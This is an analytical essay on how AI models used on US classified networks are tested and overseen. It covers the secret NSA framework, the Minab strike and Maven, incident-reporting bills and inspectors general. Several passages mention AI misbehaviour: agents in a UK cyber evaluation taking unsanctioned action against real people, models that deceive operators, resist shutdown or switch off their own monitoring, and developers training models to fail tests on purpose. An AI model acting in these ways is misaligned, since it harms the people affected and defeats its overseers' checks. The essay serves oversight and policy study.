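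The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

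The NSA is a natural choice for measuring hacking ability, since it breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones. It may also want to use the models it tests. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part. The order gives NIST only a consulting role, although Reuters reports that CAISI has a part in the testing framework.

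The White House said it met the August 1 deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House still hadn't released the framework.

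Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* cites reports that the framework covers proprietary models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities and excludes open ones. If so, it would leave out the open models made by Reflection, one of the eight companies in the Pentagon's May agreements for classified networks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly reviewed a draft and persuaded the White House not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model.

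How voluntary this is remains disputed. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites two events from June. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad release. Both events came before the framework was finished, so they aren't evidence of how it works, but developers will remember them when deciding whether to volunteer.

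### A secret test is not a test of secret use

The framework covers commercial models that developers intend to release. The test is secret, but outside researchers can run their own tests once the model is released soon afterward. They have no access to a government version that an agency runs on a classified network, or to the work it does there.

The order's benchmarks cover cyber capabilities, and a model could score very high on them while being unreliable at everything else an intelligence officer needs. If the NSA finds that a new model can break into a well-defended computer system, that finding is useful for deciding who should get the model first. It doesn't help the officer decide whether to trust the model's summary of 200 radar reports, or whether an agent built on it will send files to the wrong people.

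The 30-day window also fits government versions badly. It ends on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and a version built only for intelligence agencies may never have such a date. The order doesn't explicitly exclude government versions, and the unpublished framework may address them. But the order doesn't require anyone outside the user agency to test a model before it goes onto a classified network.

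CAISI's agreements allow both assessment after deployment and testing in classified environments, which together could let it examine a model that an agency is already using on classified work. CAISI hasn't announced any such evaluation, and would need cooperation from both the agency and the developer to conduct one.

### Independent groups and Britain's institute

No independent research group has publicly reported testing a government version of a frontier model on a classified network. Some people at these groups may hold clearances from earlier jobs, but they would also need access to the specific program. Apollo Research has proposed detailed tests for national security models but has not publicly reported running them on one.

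Federally funded research and development centers, which outside institutions run for a government sponsor, are the organizations best equipped to evaluate these models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names four candidates: centers at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. The federation wants the Pentagon to appoint such centers as third-party assessors under the executive order, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision.

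Its main argument is that these centers don't depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work. That independence is useful in judging a commercial model, but much less so when the Pentagon is using the model, since the Pentagon also pays the centers. The federation describes what the centers could do, but doesn't show that any of them has tested Claude Gov or a similar model.

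Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has far more freedom to publish than classified evaluators do. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have given it access to frontier models before deployment. UK AISI and CAISI published a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. UK AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its own cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, which the public might not have learned if the evaluation had been classified.

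The institute's work in classified settings is much less clear. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* mentions "national security–focused evaluations" when describing its partnerships with both governments, but such testing can be unclassified. The institute hasn't published an evaluation of a model in use on a British or American classified network. It might well be unable to publish one if it existed, so the lack of a published one is weak evidence either way.

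### What academics have covered

Academic researchers have occasionally studied models in military and diplomatic settings. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026), a workshop paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, identified 12 papers that directly evaluated AI for foreign policy among 79,954 records of research published from 2018 to April 2026. Five dealt with real-world settings, for example by comparing human experts with language models in war games. The other seven used substitutes such as the board game Diplomacy.

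They searched titles and abstracts for relevant terms, then used language models and human checks to classify the 1,370 most promising records. To see whether the search had missed anything, they examined 500 records it would have excluded and found no further papers.

Even with that check, the count of 12 papers is less exact than it appears. By the same 3/n rule that applies to a clean run of model tests, finding no missed papers in 500 records leaves a 95 percent upper bound of 0.6 percent. Across the roughly 78,600 records that nobody classified, that would allow about 470 missed papers, even if the 500 were a random sample. The true number is probably much smaller, because a paper on AI in diplomacy would usually mention diplomacy in its abstract, and even 470 would be a small share of the records.

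The share itself isn't very informative, since most AI research has nothing to do with foreign policy. The paper supports the narrower claim that there are very few published tests of models on this kind of work. It can't show that governments don't test models, because, as Pozniak and Sania acknowledge, governments or vendors may have classified evaluations that public research doesn't reveal.

Such tests are hard inside classified networks for the same reasons they are hard elsewhere. States hide their intentions, so testers may never learn the right answer. If a model warns that troops are about to attack and the government responds, nobody can find out what would have happened without the warning. Officials also want several things at once, such as security and economic advantage, and may disagree about which matters most.

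Pozniak and Sania suggest testing models on smaller tasks rather than on diplomacy as a whole. Testers could check whether a model cites its evidence correctly, or how often it raises a false alarm about escalation. They could also compare people working alone, the model working alone and the two together. Academics could do much of this without a security clearance, using invented scenarios and public models. An agency would still have to test whether its own version behaves the same way on real intelligence.

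### Should the benchmarks be secret?

Critics of the August framework mostly accept that some of it should be secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls security review before release reasonable in principle and wants the government to publish the standard while keeping its test methods classified. She compares this arrangement to export controls, which for decades had public thresholds for encryption and computing hardware, so companies could work out their obligations without knowing how the government assessed the products.

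Under the current framework, a developer can't predict before training a model whether the NSA will treat it as covered. De Mooy wants the government to publish the categories of capability that matter and the evidence it needs, and to offer a way to appeal. De Mooy also wants the government to publish yearly statistics on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

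Customers such as hospitals and banks may hear that a model has been through government testing, but as Campus Technology points out, they won't know which tests the government ran, what counted as a pass or how the model compares with others. Legislators can't judge from the public record whether the threshold is too strict or too loose, and several senators have asked how it works.

The Federation of American Scientists says that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Developers and researchers who had never seen a benchmark couldn't point out any faulty questions in it.

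The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. An attacker could use a detailed test of offensive hacking to learn which skills matter, and to measure and improve their own model. The same is true of a test for help with biological or chemical weapons. Publication can also ruin a test, since the questions may end up in training data and a model can then score well because it has seen the answers. A developer that knows the questions could train a model to fail them and stay below the threshold.

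Evaluators can keep test questions private without classifying them. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation uses exclusive data to grade models, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). Evaluators can also describe what a test covers and how it will be scored without releasing the questions.

Publishing a threshold carries some risk. De Mooy warns that developers can structure their training to stay under a limit on computing power, or add dangerous skills afterwards with very little computing. They could use similar maneuvers to get around a published limit on capability. She proposes using any threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests of dangerous capabilities and checks for later changes to the model. That seems better than hiding the threshold, since the developers most able to exploit a loophole reportedly saw the draft.

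Secrecy is easier to defend for models already on classified networks. A public description of the test might reveal what an agency uses the model for, and an adversary would learn from a list of failures which reports to falsify. These risks justify withholding the results from the public, but not from an evaluator outside the agency who has a security clearance.

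## What happens when a model on a classified network goes wrong?

People will discover some of a model's faults only while using it for real work. Someone who finds an error in a public model can post a screenshot, write to the developer or call a journalist. An analyst on a classified network can't lawfully do any of that if the example contains classified information, and has to report it through whatever internal channels exist.

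### An invented case

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a military headquarters asks a model on a secret network to summarize 40 intelligence reports about a building. According to one report, militia fighters stopped using the building in May, but the model writes that they have used it since May. The analyst copies the summary into a targeting brief, which a commander reads before deciding whether to approve a strike. The next morning, a colleague compares the brief with the original report and notices the mistake.

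The colleague would presumably correct the brief and tell a supervisor, who could well report it no further, since staff fix errors in drafts every day and a tired human could have misread the same sentence. For the developer to hear about the error, the supervisor would have to tell the office that manages the platform, that office would have to tell the contractor that runs the platform, such as Palantir, and the contractor would have to tell the developer. No public rule clearly requires any of them to pass the report on. The governance policy that the White House ordered in June for AI in national security systems may include such a requirement, but the White House doesn't have to publish the policy.

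This is a lucky version of the case. The false sentence reads as fluently as the true ones around it, so the error will go unnoticed unless someone opens the original report.

### Who would treat it as an incident?

The Pentagon already has several formal reporting systems, built for problems other than wrong answers from a language model.

Cyber incident reports go to the people who defend the network and, in serious cases, to the department's central cyber defense staff. Federal law defines an incident as an event that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority", or that breaks the law or a security policy. The misread date isn't an incident, because nobody broke in and the model had permission to write the summary. It might be one if an adversary had planted text in one of the reports to mislead the model, but the colleague who found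 the mistake couldn't easily tell whether that had happened.

Intelligence staff must also report "questionable intelligence activity", meaning activity that may be unlawful or may violate an executive order or the department's own policy. These reports go to a senior oversight official in the Pentagon, and the most serious ones reach a board that advises the president. If the model had compiled a file on an American whom the unit had no authority to investigate, someone should report it, but a wrong date would not qualify because bad analysis isn't illegal.

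If the colleague catches the error in time, there is no strike and nothing to report under the military's law-of-war rules. If the strike goes ahead and kills a family, anyone with credible information about a possible violation must report it up the chain of command, and military lawyers would examine it. But an honest mistake isn't necessarily a violation. The lawyers would ask whether the commander took feasible precautions and acted reasonably on the information available, and the brief placed fighters in the building. The model's error could therefore help clear the commander, and the investigators might have no reason to ask why the model made it.

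An accident investigation is unlikely in either version. The armed services investigate mishaps, which are unplanned events that injure people or damage property. Their safety investigators are good at finding technical causes because they look for what to fix, not whom to punish. If a model gave wrong maintenance advice and an aircraft crashed, they would probably find the advice. But a missile strike that hit the building the commander chose probably wouldn't be investigated as a mishap, because it went as planned.

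The remaining channel, feedback to the vendor, is the only one in which a misread date counts as a fault in itself. As far as the public record shows, it is also the only optional one. Anthropic depends on that feedback, but an engineer without a clearance couldn't read the report that the model got wrong.

### Venezuela and Iran

Two military operations in 2026 led to public questions about what a frontier model had done in them.

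The question about the January 3 raid in Venezuela was whether Claude was used, not whether it made a mistake. The official evidence is less direct than the news reports. In a memo against Anthropic, quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael complained that the company's leaders "questioned the use of their technology in our warfighting systems" during active military operations. Anthropic's reply that it had no objection suggests that Claude was in use during some operation, but the court doesn't name the operation or say how Claude was used. Claude might have helped plan the raid or translated a few documents.

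In the far more serious Iran case, missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab on February 28, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Officials' statements concern the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior US officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces and their Israeli allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. As of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the school strike, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following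 Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026).

Most of what the public knows about the causes of the school strike comes from unnamed sources. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people rather than AI. In September, Bloomberg cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as causes. Erfan (2026) summarizes the Bloomberg report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but the headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of four causes. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

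These accounts are easier to reconcile than the headlines suggest. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's intelligence record. Newer satellite images showed added walls and a separate entrance, but Semafor points out that reviewers who had only the old information had little reason to doubt that the area was a military target. The military also missed a note identifying the site as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. If Maven recommended the school because of an outdated record, the software may have worked as designed, and people may still have trusted it too much.

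Former officials similarly say in O'Connor's article that the AI systems largely did what their programmers intended, but the people using them may have been unable to keep up. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. That figure overstates the rush, because many teams work in parallel and planners had probably prepared some of the targets before the war, but the pace still leaves little time to compare old and new photographs.

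The public doesn't know whether a language model helped choose the school. Maven combines several kinds of software, some much older than its language models. In February 2024, a Central Command official said publicly that Maven's image recognition algorithms had helped identify targets for strikes that the Iraqi government condemned. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, says the Pentagon later admitted that those strikes had caused one civilian casualty.

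Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said in June that he didn't know what role Claude had played in the Minab strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He also said that the use hadn't violated Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision at Minab. He may well be right, but we still wouldn't know what that person had read beforehand, or who or what had written it.

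A mistaken strike does not show that a model was at fault. Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with two US strikes in Afghanistan: one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, including seven children. Both happened before the Pentagon had frontier models on its classified networks.

The deaths at Minab prompted the formal response, as they would have without any AI. Investigators began work in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. By July the Pentagon had released no results and had delayed a standard intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report.

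### Would a public reporting system catch it?

Public databases of AI incidents rely heavily on the press, so they can normally include a classified event only after its effects become visible. One of them, the OECD's incident monitor, has an entry on Minab titled *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026). An AI system wrote the entry in March from a press article, and the OECD warns that such entries don't represent its official views. According to the entry, Maven's recommendations contributed to the attack on the school. That may turn out to be true, but seven months later the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished and AI's role had not been publicly settled.

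The Federation of American Scientists says the monitor lacks a proper way to classify incidents, and wants Congress to guarantee a federal hub by law. A better database would still not include the hypothetical case, because no journalist would have heard of it.

Laws can require developers to report AI incidents even if the press hasn't covered them. Two states have passed such laws, and members of Congress have proposed at least two more.

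| Law or bill | Status | Usual deadline for the developer | Exception for lawful federal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 72 hours | Yes |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Introduced in the House, June 2026 | 7 days | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | 72 hours | Yes |

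All four require the developer to report incidents, and the deadline runs from the time the developer learns of the incident. A developer that can't see any prompts will seldom have anything to report. OpenAI has cleared staff, so it would probably learn of more incidents and have to report more, which means a company could reduce its legal duties by arranging to see less.

None of the four clearly covers a misread date. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", such as a model's conduct that kills more than 50 people. The conduct must also be of a listed kind, such as a killing with no meaningful human oversight, so a strike that an officer reviewed and approved wouldn't normally count, however many people it killed.

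The exception for lawful federal activity is another obstacle. In principle, an unlawful strike falls outside it, and the UN mission said there were grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. But it is hard to imagine an AI company concluding that its customer had committed a war crime in order to report to California's Office of Emergency Services.

The exception for federal activity in California's SB 53 limits only the definition of catastrophic risk. SB 53 separately requires a report if a developer or user loses control of a frontier model and someone is injured or killed. That duty could apply to an agent on a classified network, unless the federal contract forbids the report. New York's law contains the same exception, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Unlike SB 53, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*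 (2026) would require a report on a loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) is the best fit for classified networks. It has no exception for federal or classified use, and it requires the Commerce Department to set up procedures for protecting classified information in the reports. Reportable events include a model trying to deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it shouldn't have, as well as near misses in which only luck prevented serious harm. If a cleared engineer saw an agent on a secret network trying to switch off its own monitoring, the developer would have to tell Commerce within a week, or sooner if the danger was continuing.

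Representative Nathaniel Moran, the bill's sponsor, argues in his office's *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the country has had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". The bill would create such a mechanism for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. It doesn't list ordinary factual errors, though Commerce could add other categories that involve serious harm to national security or public safety. The bill also wouldn't give developers any right to see what their models do on an agency's network, so Anthropic could have complied fully and still known nothing about Minab.

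The public wouldn't see most of the reports under any of these systems. California exempts them from its public records law and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The House bill would also exempt reports from disclosure.

### The cost of silence

An agency can fix some faults itself. After Minab, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World. The headquarters in the hypothetical case could tell its analysts to open the original report before relying on a date.

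The headquarters probably can't retrain the model. If nobody has told Anthropic that Claude confuses the end of an activity with its beginning, the company has no particular reason to test the next version for that error. The fault might disappear by luck, or members of the public might run into it and complain. But if it shows up only in military report formats, or only in a government version, no public user will find it. Anthropic helped fix the refusals the CDC encountered only after it learned of them.

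When an error stays with the unit that caught it, other users of the model get no warning. Suppose a model misstated something important in one targeting brief in a thousand, a rate chosen only for illustration. A campaign with 13,000 targets, each with its own brief, would then produce about 13 bad briefs. If 13 different units each caught one, each unit could easily blame the analyst who pasted the error in, whereas someone who saw all 13 would suspect the model.

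The damage can also cross borders. Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allied governments that share a vendor or model family may all fail in the same way, and classification makes it hard to work out how many share one. If the model gives one government a wrong answer, a second government might even take the same answer from its own copy as confirmation.

Governments don't like to reveal where they use AI or to admit errors, and developers have commercial and contractual reasons to keep failures on classified networks quiet, as Pozniak and Sania point out. In contrast, METR, an outside evaluator, was able to investigate an incident involving OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and publish its findings.

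## What can inspectors general and civil liberties offices check?

An agency's inspector general is probably the official best placed to find out what a model has done on a classified network. Inspectors general audit and investigate an agency from inside it, with legal protection for their independence, and report to its head and to Congress. Their staff hold clearances, which give them access that reporters and most researchers don't have. If 13 military units each caught one bad targeting brief and blamed a careless analyst, an inspector general would be one of the few people who could request records from all 13 and notice the pattern.

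Guariglia (2026) took a gloomier view in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He warned that government and company secrecy together could keep independent auditors from examining AI systems, so the public might never learn of the systems' mistakes. His warning holds for auditors outside government, but inspectors general have a legal right to see most of what those auditors can't.

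### What an inspector general can demand

The Pentagon's inspector general covers the whole department. The NSA has its own, and so does the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery and runs part of Maven. The Intelligence Community Inspector General works under the director of national intelligence and can examine programs that involve several spy agencies.

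The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general broad access to their agencies' records. When the Department of War's office of inspector general opened an AI review in June 2026, it told the officials concerned in *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) that the act entitled it to whatever "personnel and materials" it considered necessary.

Inspectors general can also subpoena records from companies, including electronic data. An inspector general could demand test logs from Palantir or training records from OpenAI, although the company could fight the subpoena in court. The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel people outside government to testify, which most inspectors general cannot do.

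Inspectors general and civil liberties offices cannot give orders. An inspector general who concluded that a model was unsafe could recommend switching it off, and would have to alert the agency's head immediately if the problem was serious or flagrant. The head would then have seven days to send that alert to Congress. Otherwise, Congress reads about the findings in the report each office sends every six months.

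An agency head can also stop an investigation. The defense secretary may block one that needs access to sensitive operational plans, intelligence matters or certain other secrets, if the secretary decides that blocking it is necessary for national security. A review of a model that helps choose targets would almost certainly involve at least one of these. The inspector general must tell congressional committees about the block within 30 days, and the secretary must then give them reasons. The director of national intelligence has a similar power over the Intelligence Community Inspector General. A 2010 law gave both the secretary and the director a similar power over inspectors general at the Pentagon's intelligence agencies.

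The notice to Congress discourages agencies from using this power, and they usually seem to cooperate. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* for October 2024 to March 2025 states that the NSA had not refused, delayed or restricted the office's access to records. An agency can still hinder an inspector without refusing anything, for example by never having kept the record.

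### Civil liberties officers and boards

Federal law requires the Pentagon, the NSA and several other agencies to appoint a privacy and civil liberties officer. These officers advise the agency's head, review its programs and handle complaints. They can ask for internal documents but can't issue subpoenas, and they depend on the agency's leadership for their staff and influence. An officer who hears about a new model early can object before anyone uses it to search Americans' data, whereas an inspector general usually gets involved afterwards.

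The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five seats, can examine classified programs. According to PolicyRisk's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, its job is to review the executive branch's actions to fight terrorism and to check that privacy and civil liberties get proper weight. The board can ask the attorney general to subpoena a company, but it has no right to information about covert action.

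The board's focus on terrorism seriously limits its oversight of AI. If the NSA used a model to sort the communications of suspected terrorists, the board could review that. If a military command used the same model to pick targets in a war with Iran, the board would have little basis for a review, even if the model made the same kind of mistake.

The most serious reports of questionable intelligence activity go to the Intelligence Oversight Board, part of a panel of presidential advisers. The board doesn't publish its findings. It mostly relies on agencies to report themselves, so it would learn of a model's misuse only after someone inside the agency had recognized it.

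In Britain, judges must approve the most intrusive surveillance warrants before they take effect, and the same oversight office later inspects the agencies. British and American overseers meet with those of Canada, Australia and New Zealand in the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, which has an entry in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2025). The council could help them compare findings if several allies ran the same faulty model and each country's secrecy rules allowed it.

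### What the inspectors have published on AI

Inspectors general have paid attention to AI since at least 2019, when the Intelligence Community Inspector General chose it as an objective for review, according to Federal Times' *Here's how a national intelligence watchdog is improving AI oversight* (2019). The Pentagon's and the NSA's inspectors general planned a joint evaluation of whether the NSA was following government guidance as it brought AI into signals intelligence, according to Defense Daily. In August 2023 the Pentagon's office finished a classified evaluation of how the department's intelligence agencies used human language technology, a field that includes machine translation. Only the title and date of that evaluation are easy for the public to find.

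The most informative public findings concern management. Department of Defense OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) found that the Pentagon's AI office was late producing an AI policy and a plan to carry out the department's AI strategy. As a result, other parts of the department didn't know exactly what the office was responsible for, and the office and the chief information officer were unsure which of them was responsible for what. The department then supplied the plan and said it was revising its guidance. Robert Storch, the inspector general at the time, called the report "an important first step" and expected to do more.

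Between October 2024 and March 2025, the NSA's inspector general completed an audit of the agency's integration of AI. Congress had required the audit by law, and the NSA agreed with its recommendations.

The evaluation most closely tied to combat covered Maven. The Pentagon's and NGA's inspectors general issued it on February 10, 2026, 18 days before the Minab school strike. They examined how well NGA had worked Maven into its own analysis and supplied it to the rest of the military. According to the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), NGA had made significant progress and was following the department's policies, but it had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to build, standardize and maintain. The inspectors recommended a documented process with milestones and a way for users to submit requests.

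The unclassified summary contains no error rates and doesn't mention language models or outdated target records. The classified report may cover more, but its stated objective was integration, so it probably wasn't designed to find the kind of fault that later mattered at Minab.

How much the public learns about such a report also depends on who publishes it. The Department of Defense OIG (2026) says on its website that its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* is classified and that no redacted version is available. A government database entry for the report withholds even its single recommendation. But NGA's inspector general included a summary of the evaluation, with what appears to be the same recommendation, in a publicly downloadable report.

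Going by their public descriptions, none of these reviews tested how a language model behaves. The review that the Pentagon's inspector general opened in June 2026 may not either, because its purpose is to find out what happened to recommendations from five earlier reports, two of which are about quantum technologies. NGA's inspector general listed AI among the agency's management challenges in November 2025. But the office had 14 projects under way at the end of March, and none of the 11 with public objectives was about generative AI.

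The other three have classified objectives. Two of them, on NGA's support to targeting and to combatant commands, began in March, just after the Iran campaign started. They might concern AI, but there is no public evidence that they do. In June the Department of War OIG (2026) announced an "Evaluation of a Classified Program" and withheld the objective. An inspector general could therefore be examining a frontier model on a secret network without the public knowing.

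The emphasis on plans and policies reflects how auditors work, which is to measure an agency against criteria such as a law, a directive or a contract. They can easily show that an office missed a deadline the department had set. It is much harder to show that a model is wrong too often if no rule sets an acceptable error rate. The White House withdrew the 2024 framework for AI in national security systems, which would have given inspectors a list of required tests to check. Its replacement could supply new criteria even if the government keeps the text secret, since inspectors general can read classified policies.

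### The evidence an inspector would need

If a model wrote that militia fighters had used a building since May when they had actually left it that month, an inspector general investigating the error would need the analyst's prompt, the reports that the platform gave the model, and the model's answer. Security rules make it very likely that a classified platform logs who used it and when, but they don't guarantee that it keeps the full text of the prompt, reports, and answer.

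An unclassified product shows how hard it can be for an inspector to obtain a model's conversations. Anthropic's government desktop application keeps conversation history on the agency's own devices. Anthropic says agencies can use its usage exports, which contain only metering data, to answer inspectors general "without moving sensitive material". This protects privacy, but the exports don't include Claude's answers. To read the conversations, an inspector would have to collect them from individual computers, if users hadn't deleted them. Classified platforms may store conversations centrally, which would make them easier to collect.

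The Pentagon's inspector general has already had to investigate with incomplete records. In December 2025 the office reported that Secretary Hegseth had broken department policy by sending nonpublic operational information from a personal phone over Signal, a messaging app. Hegseth declined to be interviewed. The app had deleted some of the messages, so investigators relied partly on a transcript that The Atlantic had published. If records of an analyst's conversation with a model on a secret network were missing, investigators would probably have no outside copy to use.

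Even with complete logs, an inspector couldn't read everything. Suppose, for illustration, that one conversation in 10,000 involved an improper search for information about an American. A random sample of 3,000 conversations would have only a 26 percent chance of including any of them.

Risk scores could make the search far easier. If a monitor placed 80 percent of the improper conversations among the 1 percent with the highest scores, about one in 125 of those high-scoring conversations would be improper. An inspector who read 300 of them would have a 91 percent chance of finding at least one improper conversation. Claude Gov records risk scores, so such scores have existed on at least some classified systems. But they help only if the monitor detects the same kind of misconduct the inspector is looking for, and the public doesn't know what Claude Gov's monitor is designed to detect.

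Test results should also exist, at least for Claude. An inspector general could ask the department for its results and subpoena the cloud providers for theirs. The developer's results would be useful for comparison, particularly for a government version with no published system card.

The model is the easiest piece of evidence to lose. Accreditation records should show which version was running on a given date, but an inspector who wanted to learn whether an error was a fluke would want to run the same prompt many times on the same weights, with the same system instructions and documents. When a new model replaces an old one, nobody has an obvious operational reason to keep the old weights. This is a particular problem for Claude, which the Pentagon has been removing from its classified systems. If the Pentagon keeps no copy and Anthropic can't or won't supply one, an inspector could still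 read Claude's past outputs but couldn't test how often it would have produced them.

Inspectors general work slowly compared with how quickly the Pentagon changes AI models. NGA's inspector general announced one evaluation of commercial data in July 2024 and expected to finish it in May 2026, 22 months later. In that time the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, declared its developer a supply chain risk and started moving to other models.

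Finally, an auditor can check whether a test took place without knowing much about AI, but judging whether the test was good takes a specialist. Inspectors general have mostly hired auditors, investigators and lawyers, and they compete for AI specialists with companies that pay far more. They could contract for the expertise, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's inspector general does by hiring an accounting firm to audit the agency's books. For example, a cleared research center could test a model for an inspector general.

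An inspector general can also find problems that an accreditation should have prevented. In September 2025, NGA's inspector general issued an alert about unauthorized software on the agency's networks. NGA worked out how the software got there, but by the end of March 2026 it hadn't finished removing the programs or checking them for vulnerabilities. The public summary doesn't say whether any of them used AI.

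### Removals and vacancies

President Trump fired about 17 inspectors general on January 24, 2025, including Storch. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each removal, and Trump gave neither. Storch and seven others sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the firings broke the law, but she didn't reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give proper notice and remove them again a month later.

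That ruling leaves inspectors general with weak job security. A president can remove one for almost any stated reason by following the procedure, and may face no penalty beyond an unfavorable judgment for ignoring it. Still, the Pentagon's office published its criticism of Hegseth less than a year after losing Storch, so the firings evidently didn't silence it. An inspector general might be more cautious about opening an unwelcome review of a favored AI program, but the public would see no trace of a review that was never opened.

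Some posts have also lacked a permanent holder. The NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress 1 October 2025 to 31 March 2026* (2026) opens with a message from Deputy Inspector General Kevin Gerrity. A deputy also introduced the office's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) for the previous six months, which suggests that the top job was vacant. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's office did have an inspector general, who wrote the opening message of its report for the six months to March 2026.

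The House passed an anti-fraud bill in June 2026 despite opposition from many Democrats, who feared it would give the administration more political influence over inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence*).

PCLOB is in much worse condition. Trump fired its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving only Beth Williams on a board that needs three members for a quorum. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Judge Reggie Walton declared two of the firings illegal that May; the third member hadn't joined the lawsuit. Despite the ruling, the board still lacked a quorum in September 2025, according to its *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

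The board's staff have kept working under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024 for such a situation. In April 2026 they issued a report supporting Section 702, the law under which the NSA collects foreigners' communications from American companies, often along with Americans' messages. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden dismissing the report as the work of a board whose only member is a former Trump appointee. Congress designed the board so that members of both parties would have to argue over the evidence, and one member can't do that, though the staff may well have done careful work.

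The damage also reaches Europe. Travis LeBlanc, one of the fired members, pointed out in a Just Security discussion that the European Union relied substantially on the board's independent reporting to judge whether Americans were properly protecting Europeans' data.

Cuts have also reached the civil liberties officers inside agencies. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security laid off nearly all of its roughly 150-person civil rights and civil liberties office. That August the director of national intelligence announced that she would shrink her office by more than 40 percent, although it is unclear how much of the cut fell on its civil liberties staff. The Homeland Security layoffs show that an agency can nearly empty such an office while the law requiring it remains in force, though they don't directly affect military networks.

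### Reporting a classified concern

Inspectors general depend heavily on tips because they can't inspect everything. NGA's office received 4,089 contacts in six months and judged 143 of them to be actionable complaints or referrals.

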